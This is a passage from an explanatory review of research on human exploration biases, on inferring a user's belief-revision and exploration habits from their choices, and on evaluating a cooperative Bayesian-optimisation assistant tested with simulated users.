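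People clearly leaned towards the risky option. Their choices were also less consistent between two risky options than between two safe ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Tomov and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and note that earlier versions of the experiment had found the same pattern.

They then fitted a formula that combines the rules:

probability of choosing option 1 = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

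Φ converts a score into a probability, giving 50% at zero. V is the difference in expected value, and RU is the difference between the two standard deviations. TU is the total uncertainty, the square root of the sum of the two variances. The formula becomes UCB with some noise if w₃ is zero, Thompson sampling if only w₃ is above zero, and a rule closely related to softmax if w₂ and w₃ are both zero. The estimated weights were 0.166, 0.175 and 0.005, all significantly above zero.

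Dividing w₂ by w₁ gives an exploration weight β of about 1.05. At a total uncertainty of 5 points, the Thompson part raises the weight on V only from 0.166 to 0.167, so it matters mainly when people are almost certain about both options. These estimates therefore support a bonus for uncertainty more strongly than they support Thompson sampling.

People with larger values of w₂ or w₃ also did better in the task (correlations of 0.47 and 0.53, respectively). So within the range these 31 people covered, a strong preference for uncertain options helped more than it hurt.

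*Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, by Fan, Gershman and Phelps, reports similar results from a much larger sample of 985 people across two studies. Their choices depended on relative uncertainty, total uncertainty and differences in value, as a mixture of UCB, Thompson sampling and softmax would predict. People more prone to the physical symptoms of anxiety showed less directed exploration.

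Directed and random exploration also appear to have different causes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* linked only directed exploration to how heavily people discount future rewards. So a user model with β but no separate measure of randomness leaves out a real part of how people explore.

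### How far one result reaches

The chemist may also explore too much because they underestimate how much they can learn from one result about neighbouring settings, which a choice between two slot machines can't reveal. *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 241 people in three experiments. Participants earned points by clicking tiles in a row of 30 or a grid of 121, where nearby tiles gave similar rewards. They had 5 or 10 clicks for the row and 20 or 40 for the grid, and could click the same tile again. In the third experiment, the rewards came from real crop yields across a field.

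Wu and colleagues compared 27 models by how well they predicted choices in rounds left out of the fitting. The best model in each experiment combined a Gaussian process with UCB and a softmax temperature. In the first experiment, either this model or a version that favours tiles near the last click best described 66 of 81 people. The version that favours nearby tiles best described 61 of 80 people in the second experiment and 48 of 80 in the third. Rules that used only expected reward or only uncertainty predicted choices less well.

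The typical β was 0.51, 0.50 and 0.54 in the three experiments. At a β of 0.5, a person gives up 5 points of expected reward for an option whose standard deviation is 10 points higher. In the example with one known and one untried option, a person with that β would choose the untried option on the last try. In the first and third experiments, β was 0.10 and 0.15 lower among people paid for their average score than among people paid for the best single tile they found, but in the second it did not differ. Both groups found equally good tiles, so the extra exploration by people paid for their best tile seems to have gained them nothing.

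The Gaussian process has a length-scale, λ, which sets how far away a result on one tile affects predictions for others. The assumed correlation between two tiles at distance d is exp(−d²/2λ²). On the smoother grids the true λ was 2, so neighbouring tiles had a correlation of 0.88. People acted as if λ were 0.78 and the correlation 0.44. In the first experiment the typical estimate of λ was 0.5, which implies a correlation of 0.14.

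Someone who generalises this narrowly stays uncertain about places that a better-informed observer would be nearly sure about. Ignoring measurement noise, seeing one tile on a smooth grid should cut the standard deviation at the next tile by 53%. With λ at 0.78, it falls by only 10%. The UCB bonus there barely shrinks, so even with a modest β, the person can end up choosing a tile next to one that just gave a disappointing reward.

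Yet narrow generalisation can help a searcher. When Wu and colleagues simulated searches with different length-scales, searchers with a λ somewhat below the true value often earned more than those with the correct one. A lower λ makes a searcher less likely to dismiss a whole region because of one bad result.

The winning model predicted most clicks better than its 26 rivals, but it missed one sign of over-exploration. In the longer rounds, about half of the people paid for their average score began to earn less from around the midpoint, while the simulated players mostly did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that these people explored too much, but also note that short and long rounds alternated and that earnings tended to fall near the point where a short round would have ended.

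Children are a clearer case. Schulz, Wu and colleagues gave a similar task to 110 children aged 7 to 11 and 50 adults. The children explored more and earned less than the adults. The fitted models suggest that this came from a larger bonus for uncertainty and narrower generalisation rather than from more random choices.

### Costs, thresholds and the wrong number of tries

A formula can also describe the stopping thresholds that Bhatia and colleagues fitted to their treasure hunters. If a person holds z gems, opening another box adds about (1000 − z)²/1800 gems on average. At 700 gems, this gain equals the 50-gem cost of a box, so 700 is the stopping threshold. If the effort of opening a box feels like another 50 gems, the threshold drops to 576.

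Risk aversion also lowers the threshold, because only the gems in hand are certain. So effort and risk aversion can explain too little exploration but not too much. Describing excessive exploration requires a negative effort cost. Someone who enjoys opening a box as much as they would enjoy 30 gems acts as if it cost 20 gems instead of 50, and keeps searching until they have at least 810. If the pleasure is worth more than 50 gems, they open every box.

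Mental effort can also limit exploration, even when opening an option is free. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* suggests that people sometimes avoid uncertain options because working out what to explore is hard. This avoidance was associated with faster decisions and didn't impair learning. A single positive β can't describe someone who sometimes seeks uncertainty and sometimes avoids it.

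A person may also plan perfectly for the wrong number of tries. In the example of a known option against an untried one, small errors make little difference. Someone who always thinks they have one more try than they do chooses wrongly only when three tries are left, and loses 0.017 as a result. Someone who overestimates by three chooses the untried option even on the last try.

A person who counts three too many remaining tries makes the same choices in the table as someone with a β of 0.4, but their choices differ if the known payoff is changed to 0.62. The person with a β of 0.4 then takes the known option however many tries remain. The person who miscounts takes it with one try left, but tries the other option with two left because they believe they have five. Telling this person the true number would stop their over-exploration, but the UCB chooser would ignore it.

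People can also be wrong about the task itself. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards in which people chose between observing and betting. They observed more often if they falsely believed that the better bet changed over time. A chemist who held the same false belief about recipe yields would grow less sure of old results over time, and might repeat a run that had clearly failed. If the assistant's model assumes fixed yields, an option doesn't become more uncertain while it goes untried, so the assistant would have to attribute the repeat to a very large β or to chance.

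## Can an assistant infer the two biases from a person's choices?

An assistant can infer α and β from a person's choices if it already knows what the person wants and what they believed before the search began. Even then, it needs choices that distinguish the two biases. In an ordinary search, the most revealing choices come after disappointing results, but a slow reviser and a keen explorer behave alike at that point.

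### One repeat, several explanations

This example is calculated from the formulas in the last two sections and is not a published finding. A person with an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.7 faces the same choice as before, between the known option, which has a value of 0.6, and the untried one. Their UCB score for the untried option is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.289 = 0.702, so they try it, and it fails.

Bayes' rule lowers the expected chance of success to 0.333 and the standard deviation to 0.236. But this person keeps 60% of the old belief, so their expected chance is 0.433 and their standard deviation, by the variance formula for mixtures, is 0.281. The option now scores 0.433 + 0.7 × 0.281 = 0.630, which is still above 0.6, so they try it again.

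If the assistant assumes that people update by Bayes' rule, it can explain the second try only by a large exploration weight, because 0.333 + β × 0.236 exceeds 0.6 only when β is above 1.13. Someone with that β would leave a known payoff of 0.75 for an untried option, but the chemist leaves only payoffs below 0.70. An assistant that had just helped the chemist find a recipe worth 0.75 would wrongly expect them to abandon it for a new one.

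The assistant could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it had fixed β at 0.4, it would have to conclude that α is above 0.9 and that the person almost completely ignores failures.

Such errors do not cancel out over many choices, even though slow revision has the reverse effect after a success. If the first try had succeeded, this person would have scored the option at 0.763, and a Bayesian would need a β of only 0.41 to give it the same score. But after a success, almost anyone stays with the option when the alternative pays 0.6, so the choice reveals very little about β. Most of the evidence therefore comes from failures, which make β look too large.

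### Choices that tell the two habits apart

The assistant can learn more if the known payoff varies. The table gives the highest known payoff that each of three people would give up for the other option. The slow reviser is the person described above. The keen explorer follows Bayes' rule and has a β of 1.26. The firm believer also follows Bayes' rule, with a β of 1.17, but starts the search as if they had already seen nearly three successes and three failures.

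| Results so far | Slow reviser | Keen explorer | Firm believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.702 | 0.863 | 0.702 |
| One failure | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Two failures | 0.565 | 0.494 | 0.571 |
| One success | 0.763 | 0.963 | 0.749 |

The three can't be told apart after one failure. Before any results, α makes no difference, so the first row shows that the keen explorer has a larger β than the slow reviser. The fall from the first row to the second is even more useful. One failure lowers the slow reviser's limit by 0.07. For anyone who starts from the same belief and follows Bayes' rule, it lowers the expected chance of success by 0.17, so their limit must fall by at least that much, however large their β. A private liking for the option doesn't affect this comparison, because it raises the limit by the same amount before and after the failure.

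The firm believer is harder to distinguish from the slow reviser. Their limits differ by no more than 0.015 in any row, so an assistant could never tell the two apart from a handful of choices. Yet they need different treatment, because only the slow reviser has revised their beliefs too little after the failure.

Asking about beliefs helps if the assistant asks for enough detail. After the failure, the keen explorer would put the chance of success at 33%, the slow reviser at 43% and the firm believer at 44%. To tell the last two apart, the assistant would have to ask before the first result how sure the person is, for example by having them draw a chart of their beliefs, as Howe and colleagues did. The firm believer's chart would be much narrower than the slow reviser's, with a standard deviation of 0.17 rather than 0.29.

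An experiment by Gonzalez-Fernandez shows that the errors a model allows for can change which biases people appear to have. Participants estimated the share of red balls in an urn chosen from 99 different urns, and reported a full probability distribution after each of two sets of draws. When the model allowed for only two errors, the group seemed both to over-infer from the draws and to neglect base rates. When the model also allowed for other errors, such as reading too much into a streak, the evidence for over-inference disappeared and only base-rate neglect remained. These were all errors of belief, and an assistant that watches choices also has to allow for errors of exploration.

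The number of tries left can also separate the two habits, if the person's exploration depends on it, as it did in the Horizon Task. Suppose the bonus for uncertainty disappears on the last try. After one failure, the slow reviser would still prefer the option to any known payoff below 0.433, while the keen explorer's limit would drop to 0.333. A known payoff of 0.4 would then tell them apart. This wouldn't work with people whose β stays constant, since both limits would stay at 0.630.

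All this assumes the assistant can find each limit exactly. But a single choice shows only whether the limit is above or below the payoff on offer, and people sometimes choose carelessly. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues' assistant sees only 20 choices in an entire search.

### Working back from clicks to a rule

Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues (2021) had far more choices to work with in *Inverse Bayesian Optimization*. Their method runs Bayesian optimisation backwards, starting from the points a person tried and inferring which rule would have led to them.

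Twenty-eight people searched for a hidden spot on a disc nine inches across, each playing between 228 and 716 rounds. They started at the centre, and every click had to land within a fifth of an inch of the last one. The closer they came to the spot, the higher their score. A round lasted 3 to 10 clicks, and players didn't know the number in advance.

The angle of the second click in each round measured how much a player explored. After the first click, players knew how the score changed in the direction they had moved, but nothing about the direction at right angles to it. They couldn't work it out because the researchers changed the number of points per inch in every round. Continuing in the same direction after the score rose, or reversing after it fell, made the most of what players knew, while a click at right angles was pure exploration.

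To infer a rule from the angle, the researchers had to know what the players believed. They assumed that everyone pictured the surface near the last click as a flat slope and updated that picture by Bayes' rule, which in effect set α to zero. They designed the task to make this assumption plausible, and they say that without it they could not have separated beliefs from exploration.

If some players revised their beliefs slowly, the mixture formula implies that the estimates of their β would be too low. Suppose a UCB player has a β of 1, and the first click reveals a slope as large as one standard deviation of the player's initial uncertainty. A Bayesian should turn by 45 degrees. With an α of just 0.2, the player turns by 28 degrees, because they are still unsure about the direction they have already tested and so have less to gain by testing the other one. An observer who assumed Bayesian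 updating would estimate their β at 0.53. When an option had failed, slow revision had the opposite effect and made β look too large, so an assistant can't correct for it by lowering every estimate of β by a fixed amount.

Sandholtz and colleagues tried three standard rules: UCB, expected improvement, and probability of improvement, which picks the point most likely to beat the best score so far by some margin. For many players, none of the rules fitted well. One player reversed direction sharply when the score fell but kept exploring whether it rose or fell, a combination that no setting of the three rules produces.

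Sandholtz and colleagues repaired the standard rules by adding a minimum turn. The player is assumed to stay at least a certain angle away from the obvious direction, however good or bad the first result, and the angle can differ between rises and falls. For the player just described, the estimated minimum was 28 degrees after a rise and 37 degrees after a fall. On rounds left out of the fitting, a repaired rule predicted 20 of the 28 players better than the standard rules did. It did not improve predictions for the other eight, so Sandholtz and colleagues overstate the result in concluding that nearly all players explored in ways that standard rules can't capture.

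With the repair in place, the best rule for 25 of the 28 people had no bonus for uncertainty. Any exploring these 25 did beyond random variation came from the minimum turn, which stays the same however decisive the first result was. An assistant whose model contains only β would expect them to explore less after a large change in score, but many did not explore less.

None of this shows that the players explored too much. One player turned at right angles every time, nearly always to the right, and gained almost nothing on the second click. But that player gained 13.8 points on the third click, which was more than most. Over the informed clicks of a round, the player gained 61 points, compared with an average of 56. Across all players, those who explored more did worse on the second click and better on the third, and the researchers found no significant link between exploration and total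 points.

The researchers also checked the method on simulated players whose rule they knew. The method's 95% ranges contained the true rule in 83% to 99% of runs, depending on the rule and the number of clicks. They then removed the true type of rule from the candidates. As the number of clicks grew, the method tended to settle on one of the two remaining types and exclude the other, although both were wrong.

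### Separating wants from biases

So far, the assistant has known what the person wants. Reward inference usually aims to find that out, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never reveal it.

One model divides a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, but is generously assumed to know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more observations can't help.

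Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. For every such pair, there is a planner, meaning a way of turning wants into actions, that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, so the next step is to show that simplicity doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. An explanation of the chemist's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Three absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that:

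- The chemist wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The chemist is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
- The chemist hates doing exactly that, and always does what they hate most.

A program for the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become any of these.

The third step starts from the explanation we would actually accept, that the chemist wants high yields and has certain biases. If we reverse both parts, the chemist wants low yields and reliably plans for the opposite of what they want. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and its program is about as long, so we can't use simplicity to choose between the two.

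The last step is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but don't prove. A full account of someone's biases has to state how strong each one is and when it operates. Judgments about what is irrational also differ between cultures, and people change their own minds about it, so any one judgment contains information that the behaviour doesn't. And after thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple method for inferring people's wants from their behaviour.

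This step is the weakest. The reasons show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but the argument needs it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. If brains produce behaviour from something like wants and biases, the shortest program may well have that form too. But this objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is enough by itself to leave an assistant with no idea how to help, because it would think the chemist is equally likely to want high yields and low ones.

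Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people tend to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that can't be inferred from behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. They aren't pessimistic about finding some, because people often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, and so must share assumptions of this kind. Even the modest assumption that people come closer to getting what they want than to getting its opposite rules out the reversed chemist.

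Their poker example shows how assumptions and extra observations work together. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat it, but her opponent Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the strength of her hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence to mean that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would show which she wants, but only to an observer who assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

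### What extra knowledge can settle

Economists reach a similar conclusion by counting. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare how many numbers an observer can measure with how many the observer has to infer. If a person faces ten situations with three possible actions in each, the observer can measure 20 independent choice probabilities. But even if the person plans perfectly, the observer has to infer 321 numbers to describe the person's wants, beliefs about what each action leads to, and weight on the future.

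Knowing some of these numbers makes the rest easier to infer. In professional tennis, researchers can safely assume that a server wants to win the game. Axel Anderson, Rust and two colleagues used this assumption to infer what servers believed about their chances when serving in different directions, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained poor choices of serve. Rawat and Rust also describe two results that rely on variety in the data. The first shows that a person's choices in two environments with sufficiently different consequences are enough to identify what the person wants, up to a constant. The second shows that the choices of people with different planning horizons reveal both what they want and how heavily they discount the future. Both results assume that the observer knows how people turn wants into choices, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

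Sometimes extra data still leaves a range of answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people who choose without full information because attention takes effort. Observing such a person in several environments gives a set of inequalities, and any combination of wants and attention effort that satisfies all of them remains possible. An assistant could likewise keep every pair of α and β that fits the person's choices so far.

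Evans and colleagues infer a person's wants and biases from their choices by making a few assumptions about the biases. Their model of a person allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over a short delay and more gently after that. Such a person might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The model starts with a range of possible wants, beliefs and degrees of discounting, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain the person's path around a small town.

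In one test, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop. A model without discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as a random slip. The fuller model gives a 59% chance that they prefer the café and twice gave in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

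That is limited support, because the margin of error on the 54% includes an even split, and agreement with onlookers doesn't show that the onlookers are right. The 59% also depends on the model's starting assumptions, and rises if they make very random behaviour less likely. But the model excludes a person who wants to avoid both places and fails each time, because it assumes that people tend to choose what they value more. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and the rest of the inference comes from the observations.

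The people in this model can start with false beliefs, but they revise them by Bayes' rule. When the slow reviser tries a failed option again, an assistant using the model would have to attribute the repeat to an overly hopeful starting belief, a liking for the option or a slip. Adding α would be easy because the model is a short computer program, but each new bias gives the assistant another way to explain the same choice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any model of how people act on their preferences will ever be free of error outside very narrow settings. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the biases from people whose rewards the researcher already knows, instead of specifying them by hand.

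The assistant that helps the chemist is in a better position than most because it shares the chemist's goal of a high yield, so it can rule out the reversed explanation from the start. It still has to work out whether a poor choice comes from a mistaken belief or from a poor way of choosing. Rawat and Rust note that economists and machine-learning researchers have done relatively little work on that question.

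## How does an assistant plan with such a model, and does it help?

Khoshvishkaie and colleagues' assistant keeps a range of values for α and β and looks for the action that works best across that range, so it doesn't have to decide whether a poor choice came from a mistaken belief or from a liking for exploration. With simulated people, it found points that scored 6 to 10 higher on a 100-point scale than those found by an assistant that ignored its partner. It is less clear how much of that gain came from modeling the person.

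Aalto University's *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions* describes a 2022 simulation in which a self-driving car plans around its passenger's reactions. The passenger wants a healthy lunch, but the shortest route to the vegetarian food truck passes a doughnut shop, where the passenger may take over the driving. A car that predicts this takes a slightly longer route. The chemist's assistant has a harder job because it has to learn about the person and the surface at the same time.

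### From choices to a prediction

The user model combines the Gaussian process, the mixture formula and the UCB rule from earlier sections. It also adds random noise to the score of each available y before the person picks the one with the highest score. The noise allows for mistakes and makes small ones more likely than large ones.

At first, the assistant treats every pair of α and β between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After each choice, it calculates how probable that choice was under different pairs and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. To save computation, it approximates the exact answer with a bell-shaped distribution centred on the best-fitting pair. It doesn't have to infer the person's current beliefs separately, because α and the results so far determine them.

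That last step requires knowing what the person believed at the start. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues have the assistant assume that the person began with no knowledge of the surface. In four of the seven conditions they report, the simulated person had already seen five points, so the user model was wrong from the first round.

The formula for the probability of a choice is also flawed. It multiplies together the chosen option's chances of beating each alternative in a one-to-one comparison. If the person is indifferent between three options, each should have a probability of ⅓, but the formula gives ½ × ½ = ¼. If it runs over all 50 values of y, it gives 1 in 2⁴⁹ instead of 1 in 50. The assistant can therefore wrongly rule out values of α and β under which the person hardly cares which option they pick.

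### Trying out futures

The assistant chooses x by simulation, using Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning. It draws one α and one β from its current range, which together define a simulated person. It tries an x, predicts that person's y, and uses its own estimate of the surface to supply a result. Then it updates the simulated person's beliefs and continues to the next round. After simulating many people this way, it averages the rewards that followed each first x and plays the x with the highest average. With unlimited simulations, this procedure finds the best plan for the given model and reward.

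In the earlier example with two temperatures and one run left, the high temperature averages 65 if half the imaginary chemists switch to a short run (100) and half repeat the long one (30). The assistant should then choose the low temperature, which gives 70.

Suppose two runs remain, only the better result counts, and any chemist who repeats the long run gives up on it after a second 30. Choosing the high temperature twice then leads to 100 in every simulation, on either the first run or the second, while choosing the low temperature twice gives 70. The second 30 is worth getting because it changes the chemist's mind before the last run. If α were high enough, the chemist would not change their mind by then, and the assistant would have wasted both runs.

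### What the assistant tries to maximise

The reward in these simulations has two parts:

reward = R₁ + C × R₂

R₁ is the average UCB score of the y that the user model predicts the person will choose. R₂ is the average UCB score of the few most promising values of y according to the assistant's own beliefs, whether or not the person would choose them. The assistant uses only R₁ when C is 0 and weights R₁ and R₂ equally when C is 1. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues added R₂ because an exploratory or ignorant person might choose almost any y, in which case R₁ is nearly the same for every x and gives the assistant little guidance.

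They describe R₁ as showing how desirable a point is for the user, which suggests that its scores come from the person's estimated beliefs. If so, neither R₁ nor R₂ measures the result the assistant itself expects from the person's likely choice. Suppose the chemist has one run left and still expects 80 from a long run at the high temperature. If we ignore uncertainty and count only the best duration in R₂, the high temperature scores 80 + 100C and the low one 70 + 70C. The assistant picks the high temperature whatever C is, the chemist repeats the long run, and the team gets 30 instead of the 70 it would have got at the low temperature.

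When more runs are left, the simulations partly correct this, because the simulated chemists become less hopeful after each result of 30. But an assistant with this reward can still steer towards points that the person wrongly believes are good.

### Four kinds of simulated person

The simulated people followed the user model exactly, with an α of 0.1 or 0.6 and a β of 0.2 or 0.7. Each surface had three peaks of different heights. Before the search, each partner saw five points around the highest peak, five around lower peaks, or none. Every figure below is an average over three surfaces and ten sets of starting points.

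The score, from 0 to 100, is the height of the best point the team finds in 20 rounds. A poor result therefore only uses up a turn, whereas regret, as defined earlier, would include the loss from every round.

Khoshvishkaie and colleagues compared the strategic assistant with two others. The greedy assistant finds the point with the highest UCB score under its own beliefs and plays that point's x, without considering what the person will do. The random assistant picks x at random. As a rough upper bound, they also tested a single searcher that had both partners' starting points and chose both coordinates. It scored 88.9, while choosing both coordinates at random scored 52.3.

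The single searcher and the greedy assistant had a β of 0.05, because that value gave the single searcher its best results. By that standard, all the simulated people explored too much, though a person who starts with less information has more reason to explore. The typical β in Wu and colleagues' experiments was about 0.5, so users with a β of 0.2 or 0.7 are less extreme than Khoshvishkaie and colleagues suggest by calling them almost exclusively exploitative or explorative.

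| Assistant | α = 0.1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 | α = 0.1, β = 0.7 | α = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, C = 1 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| Strategic, C = 0 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 66.6 |
| Greedy | 71.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Random | 71.0 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 58.7 |
| Gain over greedy, C = 1 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Gain over greedy, C = 0 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 | −0.9 |

With C at 1, the strategic assistant beat the greedy one for all four kinds of person, averaging 76.6 against 69.4. This closes over a third of the gap to the single searcher. The greedy assistant was well ahead in the first rounds because it went straight to the best point it knew, but it then tended to stay at a lower peak while the strategic assistant kept looking.

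Scores varied widely from game to game, and the standard deviations of the strategic and greedy scores are all above 20. But each average covers 210 games. If those games were independent, the standard error of each gain would be about 2.3 points, and gains of 6 to 10 points would be unlikely to come from chance. However, the games used only three surfaces, and the gains might differ on others.

### Who gains most?

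With C at 0, the benefit disappears for the person who both revises slowly and explores a lot. The average gain is 8.4 points when β is 0.2, but 2.6 when it is 0.7. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues suggest that unpredictable choices may be the reason. Another possible reason is that when β is large, points where a result contradicted a slow reviser's beliefs keep a high UCB score, so an assistant that relies on R₁ alone would keep offering them.

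Khoshvishkaie and colleagues claim in their abstract that planning helps "as long as the user avoids excessive exploration". This fits their results for C = 0, but their main method uses C = 1, where the average gain was slightly larger for the more exploratory people (7.9 points against 6.7). In the body of the paper, they conclude that exploration made no significant difference to the margin, so the caveat in the abstract does not apply to the method they recommend.

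The paper also concludes that planning helps conservative users the most, but it is inconsistent about who these users are. Under its equation, a person with an α of 0.1 is nearly Bayesian, yet its description of the simulated people calls the one with an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.7 conservative.

| Average gain with C = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Over the greedy assistant | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Over the random assistant | 11.9 | 13.4 |

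The claim holds against the greedy assistant only if the verbal description is right, and against the random assistant only if the equation is right. The scores suggest the equation is right, because people with an α of 0.6 did worse than those with 0.1 with every assistant and at both values of β, as slower learners would. On that reading, planning improved on the greedy assistant by less for conservative people than for the others. But the difference was less than two points and could easily be chance, so the results don't show that either group gains more.

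### What each partner knew beforehand

In *Supplementary Material for Cooperative Bayesian optimization for imperfect agents*, Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues (2024) also tested a strategic assistant with a perfect user model. It was given the person's α, β and starting knowledge, so it had nothing to infer. The table lists its scores alongside those of the other two assistants, for C = 1.

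| Assistant started near | Person started near | Strategic | Strategic, perfect user model | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest peak | Highest peak | 76.3 | 72.0 | 63.6 |
| Highest peak | Lower peak | 75.4 | 73.9 | 67.4 |
| Highest peak | No points | 74.0 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| Lower peak | Highest peak | 79.0 | 81.7 | 75.8 |
| Lower peak | Lower peak | 82.1 | 83.7 | 70.1 |
| Lower peak | No points | 80.0 | 80.7 | 75.1 |
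| No points | No points | 69.5 | 71.2 | 72.1 |

In four conditions, the assistant with a perfect user model did better than the one that had to infer everything, and in three it did worse. Their averages were 76.3 and 76.6, so knowing the person perfectly brought no clear gain. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues take this to mean that the inferring assistant eventually learned the person's essential characteristics.

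It could also mean that those characteristics hardly affect the score. The paper doesn't report how close the estimates of α and β came to the true values, which would help to decide between these explanations. The assistant's false assumption that the person started with no knowledge did no visible harm either, since the assistant scored about as well with people who had seen five points as with people who had seen none.

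When neither partner had any starting points, the strategic assistant scored 2.6 points lower overall than the greedy one, a difference that could be due to chance. It scored 5 to 7 points lower with three of the four kinds of person and 8 points higher with the other (α = 0.1, β = 0.7), but each of these comparisons used only 30 games per assistant. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues suggest that planning helps little in the early rounds if the assistant has a poor estimate of the surface.

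The strategic assistant's advantage over the greedy assistant was largest when it started near the highest peak, averaging 11.1 points, compared with 6.7 when it started near a lower one. Its own average was lower near the highest peak (75.2, compared with 80.4), even though it had better information there. The advantage grew because the greedy assistant's average fell further, from 73.7 near a lower peak to 64.1 near the highest.

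The paper doesn't explain why an assistant would do worse when it knows where the highest peak is, which is a strange result. The greedy assistant may do badly because it chooses a good x that the person then wastes by picking the wrong y. But it scored just 63.6 even when the person also started with points around the highest peak. Until someone explains these low scores, they are weak evidence that planning helps most when the assistant is well informed.

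The design called for nine combinations of starting knowledge, but the tables contain only seven. In the missing two, the person has some starting knowledge and the assistant has none, as when an experienced chemist works with a new assistant.

### What the user model adds

The strategic assistant differs from the greedy one in that it predicts the person's behavior, plans several rounds ahead, and tries a wider range of x values. Any of these differences could produce the gain. With the person whose α was 0.1 and β 0.2, the random assistant scored 71.0, the same as the greedy one, although it used no information and did no planning. So the greedy assistant may have explored too little, and a larger β alone might have improved its score.

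A fairer assistant to compare against would plan ahead in the same way but use a fixed user model, such as one that treats everybody as Bayesian. The study doesn't include one, but *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) reports a comparison of this kind. An assistant suggested changes to a day trip with 100 possible sights, and simulated tourists accepted or rejected the changes. About half of the tourists refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

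One version of the assistant inferred whether a tourist had this habit, another assumed that every tourist had it, and a third assumed that none did. From about the eleventh interaction, the version that inferred the habit produced significantly better trips than the other two. In a second task, managing the stock of three products, people could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. Inferring this tendency again worked better than making any fixed assumption about it.

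So there is some evidence that inferring a bias is worth the effort when people differ sharply. But refusing to look beyond 500 metres is a much cruder habit than revising beliefs 60% too little, and easier to detect. In both tasks, the simulated people also made decisions the way the assistant's model assumed, and real people would fit that model less closely.

The simulated user learned the most about the highest peak from the random assistant, which had the lowest average score of the three. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues measured how uncertain the user still was about the peak's height after 20 rounds, using entropy, which is larger when a person is less certain. It ended between 1.16 and 1.27 with the random assistant, between 1.54 and 1.59 with the strategic one, and between 1.66 and 1.68 with the greedy one. (The paper calls this measure "user certainty" and treats higher values as better,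 but its discussion of the results makes sense only if lower values are better.) A chemist who wants to be sure that no better recipe exists may therefore need a different assistant from one who just wants a good recipe by the end of the week.

### From simulated users to people

No humans took part in the study. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues explain that their program needed about a minute to choose each action, which was too slow for working with people in real time. A chemist whose reaction takes all day could wait a minute, but a volunteer in a 20-round online experiment would spend about 20 minutes waiting.

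Later work by members of the team has also relied on simulated people. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) modelled people who forget what they have seen. A simulated person looks at an object in one room, then must walk to the matching end of a corridor, with a fixed chance of forgetting the object at each step. The assistant estimated this chance from the person's movements alone. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps, although at first it could confuse a 40% chance of forgetting with a 60% one.

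The assistant also learned to adapt its help to how forgetful each person was. It mostly left people with good memories alone and gave moderately forgetful people more help, including reminders of what they had seen. It told the most forgetful people directly where to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder at once. This is better evidence that an assistant can infer a hidden trait than anything in the cooperative search study. But the assistant's task was easier, because it knew the layout of the maze, how forgetting worked, and the eleven possible rates of forgetting.

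Pierre-Alexandre Murena, who also co-wrote the study, has turned to assistants that make suggestions. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that perfect advice can leave a person worse off. In its example, going left earns 0.5 for certain, while going right leads to a second choice, where one option earns 1 and the other loses 1. Without advice, the person goes left, and they would pick at random if they reached the second choice.

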